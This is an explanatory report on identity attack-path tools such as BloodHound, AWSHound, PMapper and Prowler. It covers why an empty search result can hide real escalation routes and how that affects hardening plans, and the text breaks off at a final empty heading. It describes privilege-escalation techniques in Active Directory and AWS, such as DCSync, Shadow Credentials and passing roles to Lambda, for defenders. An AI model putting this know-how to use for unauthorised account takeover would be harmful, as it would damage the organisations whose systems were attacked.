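# Missed Paths in Identity Attack-Path Tools: What "No Path Found" Leaves Out

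## What does an identity attack-path tool compute?

An identity attack-path tool represents the accounts and permissions in an organization's computer systems as a graph, then searches the graph for chains of steps by which someone who controls one account could take over another. Penetration testers, whom organizations hire to imitate attackers, use such tools to get from an ordinary employee's account to an administrator's. Defenders run the same search to find and break these chains before attackers can use them. The best-known tool, BloodHound, appeared in 2016 and at first covered only Active Directory, Microsoft's directory software for company networks. Similar tools now exist for cloud platforms such as Amazon Web Services (AWS).

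In this report, a principal is any account that can hold permissions: a person's user account, a computer, a role, a service account, or the identity under which an AI agent runs. The graph has a node for each principal and for many of the resources that principals use. An edge is a one-way link recording that whoever controls the first node can control the second, or that some other stated relation holds between them. An attack path is a chain of steps that leads from control of one principal to control of another principal or a resource.

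### Directories and cloud permissions

Active Directory keeps a record of the users, computers and groups on a Windows network. Each of these objects has an access control list, whose entries allow (or, rarely, deny) particular principals particular actions on that object. Permissions are therefore stored with the target. Robbins (2025), a co-creator of BloodHound, notes in *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples* that finding out who has full control of a user requires inspecting that user's own list. The account that holds this control may have no record of it. Members also gain the permissions of their group, and groups can belong to other groups, so one entry on one list may cover hundreds of people through several layers of membership.

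Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud identity service, grants permissions mainly through roles. A role assignment links a principal, a role, and a scope, which is the set of objects the role applies to. In Robbins's example, a user has the Application Administrator role over a whole tenant, which is one organization's instance of Entra ID. That user can add a secret to any service principal in the tenant. A service principal is the account an application uses to sign in, so anyone who can add a secret to it can sign in as the application.

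In AWS, the corresponding system is identity and access management (IAM). An IAM user has its own credentials, such as a password or access keys. An IAM role belongs to no particular principal, but principals that the role trusts can assume it, which means they temporarily act with its permissions. Policies are documents that allow or deny actions on resources, and AWS checks several of them for each request. *AWSHound* (2026), by SpecterOps, the security company behind BloodHound, explains that whether AWS allows a request depends on the combination of who is asking, the action, the resource, and the circumstances, such as the address the request comes from. AWS considers the principal's own policies and, for some services, a policy on the resource. Permissions boundaries, which cap what a single principal can do, and organization-wide policies can take permissions away but never add any.

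Passing a role is the AWS mechanism that matters most for attack paths. Many AWS services run code or commands for customers under a role that the customer passes to them, which requires the iam:PassRole permission. A principal that can pass a powerful role and can also create and start functions in Lambda, the AWS service for running small pieces of code, can run its own code with that role's permissions, however few it has itself. *IAM Vulnerable*, Bishop Fox's 2021 comparison of AWS tools, explains that the role must also trust the service. If no role in the account trusts Lambda, an attacker can't use the permission to pass roles this way.

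### Access graphs and attack graphs

An attack graph maps which identities can take control of which others. Auditors judge how dangerous an account is by listing what it may do. They work from a map of who may use what, which SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) calls an access graph. The two graphs differ because control over a resource often gives control over another identity, which has permissions of its own.

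Some of the permissions that do this look minor. In Active Directory, one attribute of a user's account stores keys for signing in without a password. A principal that can write to that attribute can register its own key and then sign in as the user. This technique is called Shadow Credentials, and a review that sorts permissions into broad classes such as "full control" will miss it. AWS has similar permissions. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) lists several that amount to administrator access, including the ability to edit one's own policy and the ability to create an access key for another user, which gives whatever access that user has.

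Control can also come from software outside the directory. In July 2024 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in VMware's ESXi, a system that runs virtual machines. ESXi hosts joined to an Active Directory domain gave full administrative rights to any domain group named "ESX Admins", no matter who had created it. A principal with permission to create groups could therefore take over the hosts, even though a list of its permissions would not have included anything about ESXi. Taking over the hosts also gave it control of any domain controller (a server that runs the directory) running on them as a virtual machine.

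Longer chains are even harder to notice. SpecterOps describes a typical one in AWS, where a low-privilege user can change the code of a Lambda function and so gain the role the function runs under. That role lets the user send commands to a virtual machine, and from there reach a second AWS account. No single step looks interesting, and SpecterOps thinks this is why such chains tend to go unnoticed in policy reviews. AWS offers a permissions simulator, but each call checks one principal in one account and doesn't cover what that principal could do after becoming another.

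A principal's reachable authority is everything it could come to control through any chain of steps, beyond what it was granted directly. SpecterOps uses the difference between granted and reachable authority to sell software, so its claims about that difference deserve some skepticism. But the difference is easy to verify in a directory small enough to work through mentally.

### A path in three steps

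Maria works on a company's help desk. Her account belongs to the Desktop Support group, which has administrator rights on a computer called PC-17. Viktor is a domain administrator, with full control of the company's directory. He logged in to PC-17 this morning to repair something, and his session is still open.

The path from Maria to Viktor runs like this:

1. Maria is a member of Desktop Support, so she has whatever permissions the group has. BloodHound draws an edge of the type MemberOf from her to the group.
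2. Desktop Support has administrator rights on PC-17, so Maria can do as she likes with that machine. The edge type is AdminTo.
3. Viktor has a session on PC-17. While he is logged in, the machine holds the tokens that prove to other machines that he is Viktor, and someone with full control of the machine can use them to act as him. The edge type is HasSession, and it runs from the computer to the user.

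Maria, or anyone who steals her password, can therefore become a domain administrator. Yet an auditor who looked up her permissions would find a help-desk employee with rights over one desktop computer, which is unremarkable. The access control list on Viktor's account need not mention her or her group. The third step depends on where someone is logged in rather than on a permission, and that may change within hours.

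Edges point in the direction of attack. A membership edge runs from user to group because the member gains the group's powers, but the group gains no power over the member. Robbins recounts that the first version of BloodHound had only these three edge types and three node types: users, computers and groups. He attributes much of its early success to how well the edges connect. A user at the end of one chain belongs to other groups, which have rights on other computers, where other people have logged in. Paths in real networks crossed many machines and went from one domain into another.

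### The tools and what they cover

BloodHound relies on separate programs, called collectors, to read permissions and supply the data for its graph. SharpHound collects from Active Directory and AzureHound from Entra ID. By 2025 the graph also covered Active Directory's certificate services and hybrid paths, which cross between a company's own network and the cloud. SpecterOps' *BloodHound Community Edition v8 Launches with OpenGraph* (2025) introduced OpenGraph, a feature that lets users import identity data from other systems, starting with GitHub, Snowflake, 1Password and Microsoft SQL Server. In July 2026 SpecterOps (2026) announced that the commercial edition would cover AWS and Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which gives AI agents their own identities. AWSHound, a free collector, followed in August. It reads an AWS account or a whole organization of accounts, works out offline which permissions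 remain in effect under all the layers of policy, and writes the result as a BloodHound graph.

PMapper (Principal Mapper) is an older open-source tool that covers only AWS. It treats users and roles as nodes and simulates AWS's authorization rules on the analyst's machine. Its author, Steringer (2021), says in *Tool Release* that its queries follow chains in which one principal can obtain another's credentials. So when an analyst asks who can read a certain file, the answer includes principals that would first need to obtain another principal's credentials.

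Two other AWS tools often appear in the same comparisons but do a simpler job. Salesforce's *Cloudsplaining* checks policies for violations of least privilege (giving an account only the permissions its work requires) and ranks them by risk. Rhino Security Labs' *Pacu* is a framework for testing an AWS account as an attacker with stolen keys would, and one of its modules scans for permissions that allow escalation. When Bishop Fox compared the tools in September 2021, PMapper followed chains and these two did not. In one example from that comparison, a role can make itself an administrator, and two users, Alice and Bob, can assume the role. A tool that only lists risky permissions will flag the role but miss Alice and Bob, who can gain administrator access through it.

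Prowler is a general security scanner for cloud accounts. Its graph feature, described in Prowler's *Attack Paths*, works only on AWS so far and is designed differently from BloodHound's. Users choose a ready-made query from a library or write their own. Each ready-made query looks for one pattern of escalation, exposure or misconfiguration.

### What the search returns

A BloodHound user picks a starting point and an end point, such as the user "bob" and the group "domain admins" in SpecterOps' documentation. If the graph contains a route between them, the screen shows the nodes and edges that connect them. Clicking an edge brings up an explanation of the relation and how an attacker could use it. According to SpecterOps' *Get the shortest path graph*, the tool's API returns the shortest path as data, listing its nodes and the source, target and kind of each edge.

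Pathfinding follows only traversable edges, which SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges* defines as those an attacker can use to take control of the node at the edge's end. The other edges stay in the graph for people to look up, and they are often the majority. For example, AWSHound can draw 156 kinds of edge, of which 36 are traversable.

This is a reachability problem. Given a set of nodes, a set E of traversable edges, a start s and a target t, the tool checks whether some sequence of edges in E leads from s to t. Textbook algorithms solve it exactly, even on graphs far too large for a person to search by hand. One AWSHound run over more than 500 AWS accounts produced about 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million edges in roughly fifteen minutes. But the answer is exact only for the edges in E. Whether E matches what an attacker can do in the real system depends on the edge catalog, the full set of edge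 types that a given version of the tool can draw.

When a Prowler query matches nothing, it produces an empty graph and an informational message. Prowler's documentation lists common reasons for this: the environment does not contain the pattern, the scan lacked the permissions to collect the data, or the graph server was unavailable. The list does not include the possibility that an escalation route exists but nobody has written a query for it. Prowler's *Active Queries* explains that the hosted version hides queries that came back empty for a given scan, so that users don't have to open them one by one. As a result, when a technique is missing from the menu, users can't tell whether Prowler looked for it and did not find it or never looks for it at all. To find out, they have to consult the full catalog, which Prowler publishes on a separate site.

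### Two ways to be wrong

A false positive is a reported attack path that would not work. Suppose a firewall blocks every connection to PC-17. SharpHound does not collect firewall rules, so BloodHound would still show Maria's path to Viktor. Robbins and his colleagues knowingly accepted this kind of error because, in their experience with hundreds of corporate networks, companies rarely block connections between parts of their internal networks.

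A false negative is a real attack path that the tool does not report. Suppose there is no firewall, but BloodHound has no rule for logged-in users. Viktor's session is still open and Maria can still become him, but the search from Maria stops at PC-17, and a query for paths from her to Viktor returns nothing. HasSession would then be an unmodeled edge type, which is a way of gaining control that works in the real system but has no rule in the catalog.

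False positives are easier to discover than missed paths. The tool shows a false positive as a named chain of steps, which an engineer can test and dismiss. SpecterOps asks AWSHound's users to report any path they don't believe, because its developers can learn about their evaluator from a wrong edge. Users can't report a missed path this way because the tool never shows it to them.

In practice, these tools can miss even known ways to gain control. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (December 2025) listed 65 known ways to escalate privileges in AWS, and for 27 of them, none of the open-source tools it had examined contained a check. The list includes only methods that somebody had already documented. An empty search result therefore doesn't rule out a path that relies on a method the tool doesn't cover.

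## How does a permission become an edge, and where can one be lost?

A permission passes through several stages before it can appear in an attack path. A collector reads it from the directory or cloud account. The tool then works out whether other policies limit it, applies a rule that turns it into an edge, and marks that edge as traversable or not. The search runs last. The tool can miss a real path for five reasons: the collector did not read the data, the tool evaluated a policy wrongly, no rule covers the technique, the search does not follow the edge, or the data are out of date.

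### From policy to graph

Suppose an AWS role called Deployer has a policy that allows "lambda:*", meaning every action in the Lambda service. A Lambda function called Billing, in the same account, runs under a powerful role called BillingAdmin.

AWSHound's collector sends AWS only read requests. A single request returns every user, group, role and policy in the account, and other requests list the Lambda functions and the role each one runs under. The rest of the work happens offline.

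AWSHound next evaluates the policies. It can't test "lambda:*" directly, so it uses a built-in list of AWS actions to expand the wildcard into real action names. One of these is lambda:UpdateFunctionCode, the permission to replace a function's code. According to SpecterOps, the tool then combines everything Deployer's policies allow and removes whatever the limiting policies and explicit denials rule out.

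The function may also have a policy of its own, which AWS combines with the principal's policy differently for different services. For Lambda functions and S3 storage buckets, either policy can grant access if the principal and the resource are in the same account, but both must grant it if they are in different accounts. Assuming a role always requires both permission for the principal to assume it and a trust policy on the role that accepts the principal. Keys in KMS, the AWS encryption service, follow separate rules built around the key's own policy. A tool would therefore draw edges that don't work if it applied the S3 rule to roles, and miss working edges if it applied the role rule to S3.

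If Deployer's permission remains after these steps, AWSHound draws an edge called AWS_CanUpdateLambdaCode from Deployer to Billing. Under another rule, it draws an AWS_RunsAs edge from Billing to BillingAdmin, because code in a function has the permissions of the function's role. The search can follow both edges, so it finds that Deployer can become BillingAdmin.

BloodHound handles Active Directory and Entra ID in a slightly different order. It first stores many configuration facts in the graph, then adds new edges based on patterns among them, a step called post-processing. Robbins describes the finished graph as a prediction of what the authorization system will allow. The HasSession edge from PC-17 to Viktor, for example, stands in for perhaps a dozen Windows components that the graph leaves out. SharpHound works remotely, so it can't read the permissions on Viktor's login tokens, which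 are readable only on the machine itself. BloodHound's developers instead relied on knowing that control of a machine gives control of its logged-in users. Every rule in the catalog contains similar knowledge that a person had to supply.

### Edges built from several permissions

Some permissions give control only in combination. The domain controllers in an Active Directory network each keep a copy of the directory and send one another updates. BloodHound shows two of the permissions to request these updates as GetChanges and GetChangesAll. A principal with both can request directory data as if it were a domain controller, including the password hashes (scrambled passwords) of every account in the domain. This is the DCSync attack, which requires both permissions and amounts to control of the whole domain.

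BloodHound stores GetChanges and GetChangesAll as non-traversable edges. SpecterOps' *ADCS Attack Paths in BloodHound* (2024) explains that post-processing combines them into a traversable DCSync edge from the principal to the domain. A displayed path shows only DCSync, though a user can look up the two edges behind it. According to a security researcher who blogs as simondotsh, BloodHound had no DCSync edge before version 4.2.0, so analysts had to query for both permissions themselves. SpecterOps also documents a separate edge, SyncLAPSPassword, which combines GetChanges with a third permission, GetChangesInFilteredSet, and covers the managed passwords of local administrator accounts.

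AWSHound has a similar edge made from three permissions. Permission to create roles, on its own, produces only an empty role that nobody can use. Permission to attach policies to roles helps only if the principal can already reach a role, and permission to assume roles helps only if some role trusts the principal. A principal with all three doesn't need an existing powerful role, because it can create a role that trusts it, give that role administrator permissions and assume it. AWSHound represents this as one traversable edge, AWS_CanCreateAndAssumeAdminRole, and records on the edge which policy granted each permission.

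That edge points at the account because the principal gains control of the account. Robbins gives a practical reason for a similar choice in BloodHound. One certificate-based edge, which depends on nine conditions, means that a principal can impersonate anyone in an Active Directory forest (a group of linked domains). Drawing an edge to each of those users could add millions of edges, so BloodHound draws a single edge to the forest's root domain. But a search that reaches a domain or an account must then be able to continue to what is inside it, so AWSHound makes its AWS_Contains edge, from an account to its contents, traversable.

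### Edges the search does not follow

SpecterOps calls AWS_Trusts the clearest example of AWSHound's 120 non-traversable edge types. It records that a role's trust policy accepts a given principal. That is only half of what assuming the role requires, so the search ignores this edge and follows AWS_CanAssumeRole, which AWSHound draws when both halves are in place. The trust edge is still useful for other questions, such as which roles trust an outside company, whether or not anyone there can use them today.

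Permission to decrypt with a KMS key is also non-traversable, in this case because decryption gives an attacker data but not control of another principal. AWSHound therefore treats a key as the end of a path. It treats permission to read a stored parameter the same way, even though parameters often hold passwords and other secrets.

I think that last choice is open to argument, and BloodHound's own treatment of Azure goes the other way.

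SpecterOps lists AZGetSecrets, the permission to read secrets from an Azure key vault, as traversable. If a stored secret is the password of a more powerful account, reading it gives control of another principal. AWSHound can't detect such cases because it never reads parameter values. In its developers' demonstration, one role must read a stored parameter to get the identifier it needs to assume a role in the next account. AWSHound draws that step as a role assumption with a condition attached. If the parameter had held a password instead, the search would have stopped there.

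Composite edges can lose paths too. Simondotsh describes a principal that has GetChanges and can add members to a group that has GetChangesAll. The principal can add itself to the group and then carry out DCSync. Before it joins, neither the principal nor the group has both permissions, so under the rule SpecterOps documents, neither gets a DCSync edge. The search can go from the principal to the group but no further. The graph contains all the relevant facts, and an analyst who looked up the two permissions could combine them by hand.

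A path can disappear even when its edge type is in the catalog. BloodHound's Contains edge, which links a directory container to the objects inside it, is an example. The edge represents both the reach of group policies (settings that administrators apply to users and computers in bulk) to those objects and the way the objects can inherit permissions set on the container.

By default, Active Directory overwrites the permissions on protected groups such as Domain Admins every 60 minutes from a template that blocks inheritance. Control of the container therefore doesn't give control of the group through inherited permissions, but BloodHound showed a path that assumed it did. In one real assessment, trusting such edges would have led simondotsh to report far too many users as having a path to domain administration. Deleting the Contains edges to protected objects removes these false paths, but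 it also removes real paths that use the same edges for group policy. Simondotsh's solution was to add a new edge for the group-policy paths before deleting the Contains edges.

SpecterOps tried something similar in BloodHound 7.6. It made Contains non-traversable and introduced four narrower edge types, including one for inherited permissions and one for the users and computers that a group policy applies to. Version 8.0 reversed the change because it slowed the software down, and SpecterOps' *Contains* now lists the edge as traversable. The current design keeps the group-policy paths but also produces some false ones.

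### Data the collector did not read

AWSHound has nine collectors, each for one AWS service. SpecterOps is unusually open about their limits:

| Collector | What it reads | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IAM | Users, groups, roles, policies, outside identity providers | No assignments from IAM Identity Center, the AWS single sign-on service |
| Organizations | Accounts and organization-wide policies | Normally needs access from the management account |
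| S3 (storage) | Buckets, their policies and access settings | Off by default; at most 1,000 objects per bucket |
| KMS (encryption) | Keys, key policies and grants | No edges for principals in other accounts |
| SSM (systems management) | Names and types of stored parameters; managed machines | No parameter values |
| EC2 (virtual machines) | Machines and the roles they carry | No firewall rules, network routes or startup data |
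| Lambda | Functions, their settings, roles and policies | No function code or contents of environment variables |
| CloudFormation (deployment) | Stacks and the roles they run under | No templates, parameters, outputs or change sets |
| EKS (Kubernetes clusters) | Clusters and their links to IAM roles | Nothing read from inside Kubernetes |

One of the more important gaps involves IAM Identity Center, which many companies use to give their staff access to AWS. AWSHound doesn't collect the records of who was assigned which access, so its graph lacks the start of any path that begins with one of those assignments. AWSHound also can't detect when a developer has left another account's access key in a function's environment variables, which gives anyone who can read them access to that account.

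Whole accounts can be missing as well. To collect from an organization, AWSHound has to assume a role in each account. If it can't do so in one of them, it logs the failure and skips that account. This is sensible in an organization with 80 accounts, but the search will then find no paths that depend on data from the skipped account.

Missing data can also produce false paths. Without the Organizations collector, AWSHound has no data on organization-wide limits and may draw edges that those limits would block. When it can't read a KMS key policy, however, it draws no edge.

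The person running a tool may be able to see only part of the system. Nguyen, Ho and To (2025) argue in *SkyEye* that AWS tools that explore an account one stolen credential at a time produce significant false negatives, because each credential can read only some of the policies. For example, one user might be able to list the roles and another to read their policies, but neither can see the path alone. Their tool combines what several credentials can read. This problem mainly affects penetration testers, since a defender can usually give the collector read access to everything.

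Collectors also have bugs. Active Directory accounts moved from another domain can keep their old identifiers and the permissions that went with them. BloodHound represents this with HasSIDHistory edges. In its notes for version 8.0, SpecterOps (2025) reported a fix to SharpHound that made these edges appear again for users and computers. The catalog had listed the edge type even while the edges were missing. In March 2026, SpecterOps fixed a fault that could make SharpHound skip certain certificate authority objects, and another that could drop group data for some machines during post-processing.

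An edge can be lost even without a bug, when a new rule needs a newer collector. SpecterOps' *Release Summary* (2026) lists two certificate-related techniques that BloodHound began to cover in November 2026, using data that only the latest version of SharpHound collects. A company that updates BloodHound but keeps its old collector will have the new rules without the data they need.

### Policies evaluated wrongly

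A tool can read every policy and still produce the wrong result about what a principal may do. In September 2021 Bishop Fox tested this by running PMapper, Cloudsplaining, Pacu and AWSPX, a graph tool that covered only three AWS services, on a deliberately misconfigured AWS account. Some test cases were real escalation paths that a tool should find, and others looked dangerous but did not work.

The results were as follows. The last column gives the main error to expect from a tool that lacks the capability.

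| Capability | PMapper | AWSPX | Cloudsplaining | Pacu | Error if absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checks both users and roles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Missed path |
| Combines permissions from several policies | Yes | No | No | Yes | Missed path |
| Follows chains of principals | Yes | Yes | No | No | Missed path |
| Handles NotAction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Missed path |
| Handles conditions | No | No | No | No | Either |
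| Handles limits on which resources a permission covers | Yes | Yes | No | No | False path |
| Checks which services a role trusts | Yes | Yes | No | No | False path |
| Handles a denial in the same policy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | False path |
| Handles a denial in another policy | Yes | No | No | Yes | False path |
| Handles organization-wide policies | Yes | No | No | No | False path |

In the simplest kind of missed path, the permissions are split across two policies. Suppose one policy lets a user pass roles to AWS services and a second lets the same user start virtual machines. Together, they let the user start a machine under a more powerful role. AWSPX and Cloudsplaining examined one policy at a time, so they would not have flagged either policy as an escalation.

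A policy that uses NotAction lists exceptions and allows every other action. If an administrator excludes ten dangerous actions but forgets an eleventh, the policy allows the eleventh without naming it, and a tool that only searches for the names of dangerous actions will miss it. Pacu did not handle NotAction policies in 2021.

None of the four tools handled conditions correctly. Bishop Fox built one role whose condition was always true, because it required a login token issued after the start of 2020, and another whose condition was always false, because it required a token issued before then. A tool that ignores conditions treats both roles alike, so it gets one of them wrong. PMapper could account for conditions if the analyst supplied the details by hand, but its ready-made escalation query did not fully evaluate them. Some conditions depend on facts that no collector can gather in advance,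 such as the network address of a future request.

These results come from five-year-old versions of the tools, and Bishop Fox warned at the time that the results would soon be outdated. Better code can fix the errors, and an analyst can also check a suspicious result against AWS's permissions simulator.

### Data out of date

A graph describes the system as it was when the collector last ran. If an administrator adds Maria to a powerful group an hour later, the search won't find her new paths until the next collection.

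Login sessions are harder to keep current. SpecterOps' *Data retention* explains that BloodHound Enterprise treats HasSession edges as signs of where people tend to log in, not as a record of who is logged in at a given moment, so it keeps a session edge even if the next collection finds that the user has logged out. By default, it deletes the edge after three days without a new sighting. The default for other data is seven days. SpecterOps (2024) shortened both periods in version 6.0.

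Suppose Viktor logs in to PC-17 every Monday morning and the collector records his session. By Friday the edge has expired, and a search from Maria to Viktor finds no path. But an attacker with Maria's account can wait until Viktor logs in again on Monday. Keeping sessions longer would preserve this path, along with many others that no longer exist.

### Techniques without a rule

CloudFormation, the AWS deployment service, creates and changes groups of resources called stacks. If a stack runs under a privileged role, anyone who can update the stack effectively holds that role. When Bishop Fox tested for this in 2021, none of the four tools reported it. The test used the technique in its simplest form, with a single policy and every other requirement already in place, so it required no difficult evaluation. AWSHound now draws an edge for the same permission because somebody wrote a rule for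 it and a collector to find the stacks.

More data can't make up for a missing rule, because a tool creates every edge in its graph by applying a rule to the data it has collected. Collecting more data or evaluating it more accurately doesn't add rules. If BloodHound had no rule for logged-in users, SharpHound could check PC-17 for sessions every minute, and those checks would never add an edge from PC-17 to Viktor.

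A missing rule often comes with missing data, because developers build collectors to read what their rules need. SharpHound traditionally did not read the part of the directory that holds certificate settings, and SpecterOps extended the collector when adding the certificate-based edges. AWSHound's developers plan to add collectors for the AWS services Bedrock, ECR, ECS and CodeBuild. They chose these because in each, a role gets attached to something that runs code, which is how many AWS attack paths work.

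SpecterOps chose the coverage of its commercial AWS product in a similar way. In *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier*, Kohler (2026), the company's chief product officer, says that coverage began with the ten services where its own testers most often see escalation and movement between accounts. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it favors techniques that testers already know and use. Kohler also notes that paths between platforms can be analyzed only where the connecting relationships are "present and modeled". A collector can supply data on those relationships, but someone has to understand the technique and write it down before they can be modeled.

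An analyst can check for the other causes of a missed path by reading AWSHound's log for skipped accounts, querying non-traversable edges, and looking up the date of the last collection. But a missing rule leaves no failed request or error message, because the tool never tried to apply it. AWS's simulator doesn't help much either, since it can confirm that a user may update a certain stack but not that doing so gives the user control of the stack's role.

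## Why can one missing edge type hide every route to a target?

A search can get from one part of a graph to another only if a rule has created an edge between them. If every real route to an account depends on the same technique, and the catalog has no rule for that technique, the search will find no path to the account. The number of real paths this hides depends on how many principals can reach the start of the missing edge and how much can be reached from its end.

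### The search result as a lower bound

For a fixed set of collected data and an edge catalog C, let R_C(s) be the set of nodes that the search reaches from a principal s along the edges that C's rules create. Let A(s) be the authority that s can reach in the real system.

Adding a rule to C can add edges but can't remove any, as long as the other rules stay the same. Every old path still exists, so R_C(s) either grows or stays the same. But replacing a rule can remove paths. For example, some paths could have disappeared when SpecterOps temporarily replaced BloodHound's Contains edge with narrower ones.

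Now suppose every rule is correct, meaning that control of an edge's start really does give control of its end. Someone who controls s can take the first step of a path, which gives them control of the next node, and so on to the end. Everything the search reaches is therefore within the principal's real reachable authority:

R_C(s) ⊆ A(s)

This makes the search result a lower bound. If a search from s to a target t finds nothing, t is outside R_C(s) but may still be inside A(s). Assuming the data are accurate and complete, the empty result rules out only chains made entirely of techniques in the catalog, so a chain with even one step that the catalog lacks could still reach t. An upper bound would require rules that cover every way of gaining control, or rules that deliberately overstate reach, and the search cannot check whether C meets either condition.

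The lower bound is only approximate, because some rules produce edges that don't work. Robbins explains that BloodHound's model ignores access control entries that deny a permission, because he and his colleagues found them extremely rare across hundreds of Active Directory environments. Some edges also lead to computers that are switched off. R_C(s) can therefore include nodes the principal can't control while missing others that it can.

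The argument also assumes that no step prevents a later one. If Maria had to restart PC-17 to take control of it, Viktor's session would end before she could use it. The path would fail even though each edge was correct on its own.

### How much one edge can add

Suppose a new rule draws one edge, from node u to node v. Any path that didn't exist before must use this edge. The part of the path before the edge runs from some starting point to u, and the part after it runs from v to some end point, both along old edges. The number of newly connected pairs of a principal and a node is therefore at most

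(principals that can reach u, counting u if it is a principal) × (nodes reachable from v, counting v).

The exact number is this product minus the pairs that already had a path.

For example, suppose 400 employees belong to a group called Branch Staff. The group can change a setting on a service account called Deploy, which has administrator rights on 24 servers. Anyone who can change this setting can sign in as Deploy, but the tool has no rule for this technique, so it leaves out the edge from Branch Staff to Deploy. All 400 members can reach the group, which doesn't count as a principal because it isn't an account. The missing edge leads to 25 nodes, Deploy and its 24 servers. If the members have no other route to these nodes, adding the edge creates 400 × 25 = 10,000 new pairs.

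Without the rule, an analyst could search from every member to each of these nodes and get 10,000 empty results. All of them would be wrong for the same reason, so the large number would not be evidence that Deploy is well protected.

The same edge can also add no new pairs. Suppose Branch Staff has administrator rights on a computer where Deploy is always logged in. The search can already go from each member to the computer, then to Deploy and its servers, so all 10,000 pairs are connected without the new edge. If only 300 of the members had such a route, the new edge would add 100 × 25 = 2,500 pairs for the other 100 members.

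An edge that connects to little else adds few reachable pairs. If no other principal can reach u and v leads nowhere, the edge from u to v adds at most one pair.

Adding two missing edge types together can create far more pairs of connected nodes than adding each one separately. Suppose the catalog lacks one technique that lets Branch Staff take over an account called Relay, which has no other known connections, and another that lets Relay take over Deploy. Adding only the first technique creates 400 new pairs, one for each member who can now reach Relay. Adding only the second creates 25, because Relay can now reach Deploy and its servers. Adding both creates 10,425, because each member can now reach 26 nodes and Relay can reach 25. Someone who judged the techniques separately would count only 425 of these pairs and conclude that neither technique mattered much.

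The effect of a missing edge type also depends on how many known paths the network already has. Ngo's doctoral thesis, *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026), cites a report that about 70% of users in surveyed networks had at least one path to Tier Zero, the accounts and systems with full control over the directory. In such a network, one more edge to Tier Zero often gives people a second route to something they could already reach. The missing edge type matters more as defenders remove the known routes, and it can do the most damage just after a successful cleanup, when the tool reports no paths and the only remaining routes are those it can't show.

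### Repairs that leave a route open

A cut is a set of edges whose removal leaves no path from a given start to a given target. Defenders want small cuts because each removal takes time and may block access that somebody needs. Finding the smallest cut is a standard graph theory problem called minimum cut.

A cut computed from the tool's graph blocks the paths in that graph, but it may not block all the real ones. Suppose the tool shows two separate routes from Branch Staff to Deploy, each through a different computer. Removing one edge from each route cuts both, and a new search finds no path. But all 400 members can still change the setting on Deploy and take over the account and its 24 servers. The defenders needed three removals, and the tool could identify only two. Adding edges to a graph never makes its smallest cut smaller, so the number of repairs a tool calculates is also a lower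 bound on the number needed.

Where defenders make the cut matters too. If they mainly want to protect one server, they can remove Deploy's administrator rights on it. This blocks every route to the server that runs through Deploy, including the unmodeled one. It doesn't block another unmodeled edge that leads straight to the server, and they may not be able to remove the rights if Deploy needs them.

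Missing edges can also lead defenders to make repairs in the wrong order. SpecterOps has not published the full method that BloodHound's commercial edition uses to rank edges on the way to Tier Zero, so Ngo describes it from a patent. An edge's score is the number of nodes that can reach its start. Suppose one of Deploy's servers leads to Tier Zero, but the tool knows of no route from Branch Staff to Deploy. The score of the edge from Deploy to that server will be too low by 401, counting the group and its 400 members. The edge could then rank near the bottom of the list, even though 400 people could use it to reach Tier Zero.

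### Do hardening studies allow for missing edges?

*Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Ward and colleagues, 2022) treats the choice of which edges to remove as a game. The defender can block a limited number of edges. The attacker sees which ones are blocked, then picks the starting point and path most likely to reach Domain Admin. Each edge has a failure rate, which the paper sets at 20% for login sessions and 5% for group memberships and administrator rights.

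One of the artificial test networks had 2,000 computers, and its graph had about 6,000 nodes and 19,000 edges. When the defender could block ten edges, the best choice of ten reduced the attacker's success rate to 26.3%. A simpler method, which repeatedly picked the single edge that helped most, reduced it only to 49.9%.

Guo and colleagues treat the graph as complete. They define an edge as existing access or a known exploit, and their attacker chooses only among paths in the graph. Their experiments include only three edge types: MemberOf, AdminTo and HasSession. If the real network also had an unmodeled edge from one of the attacker's starting points straight to Domain Admin, with a 5% failure rate, the attacker would succeed at least 95% of the time, no matter which ten known edges the defender had blocked.

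An earlier paper from the same research group, *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2021), makes the stronger assumption that the attacker follows BloodHound's advice and takes a shortest path. Such an attacker never uses a technique that BloodHound lacks. This simplification is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but the blocking plans that both papers call optimal are optimal only for the graph the researchers started with.

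One of the 2022 results could help against missing edges, although the researchers proved it for a different purpose. On a stretch of path without branches, the defender never needs to block more than one edge, and can choose the blockable edge nearest the end. An attacker who joins the path partway along through an unmodeled edge will still run into the block. But in the researchers' experiments, edges close to Domain Admin are the least likely to be blockable, so the defender often has to block an edge farther away, which an unmodeled edge can more easily bypass.

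Ngo comes closer to the problem by studying edges that appear and disappear, such as login sessions. If a snapshot of the network misses a session, an attacker can wait for that session and bypass any defense based on the snapshot. Ngo therefore places decoy machines, called honeypots, where they work well across many snapshots. But more snapshots can't reveal an edge that has no rule. Ngo's suggestions for future research include unpredictable sessions, but not missing edge types.

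One advantage of honeypots is that they can stop an attacker who arrives by an unmodeled edge. In Ngo's model, an attack fails when the attacker enters a honeypot, regardless of the route taken. However, the route must pass through a honeypot, and Ngo's algorithms choose honeypot locations using known paths.

Two studies of other kinds of networks suggest what happens when defenders plan with an incomplete graph. In *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), simulated attackers knew a whole attack graph, while defenders could check only a random selection of its nodes, for example 75% of them. Both defense strategies in the study did worse than with full knowledge, by about the same amount. If that holds more generally, comparisons between hardening algorithms on incomplete graphs may still be valid even when the algorithms' estimates of an attacker's success are too low.

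*Computing Optimal Security Strategies for Interdependent Assets* (2012) found that errors in the defender's map of the network do more damage when attacks spread easily. When each link had a 50% chance of passing on a compromise, even a small amount of error left the network much more vulnerable. When the chance was 10%, the error made little difference. Guo and colleagues assume that directory edges work 80% to 95% of the time, which would put Active Directory among the networks where small errors matter. The comparison is loose, though, because failures in the 2012 study spread by chance rather than along a path an attacker chooses.

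The errors in both studies were random, but a missing edge type removes every edge of one kind, and an attacker who knows the technique can look for those edges. I therefore expect these results to understate the problem.

### What the theory of protection assumes

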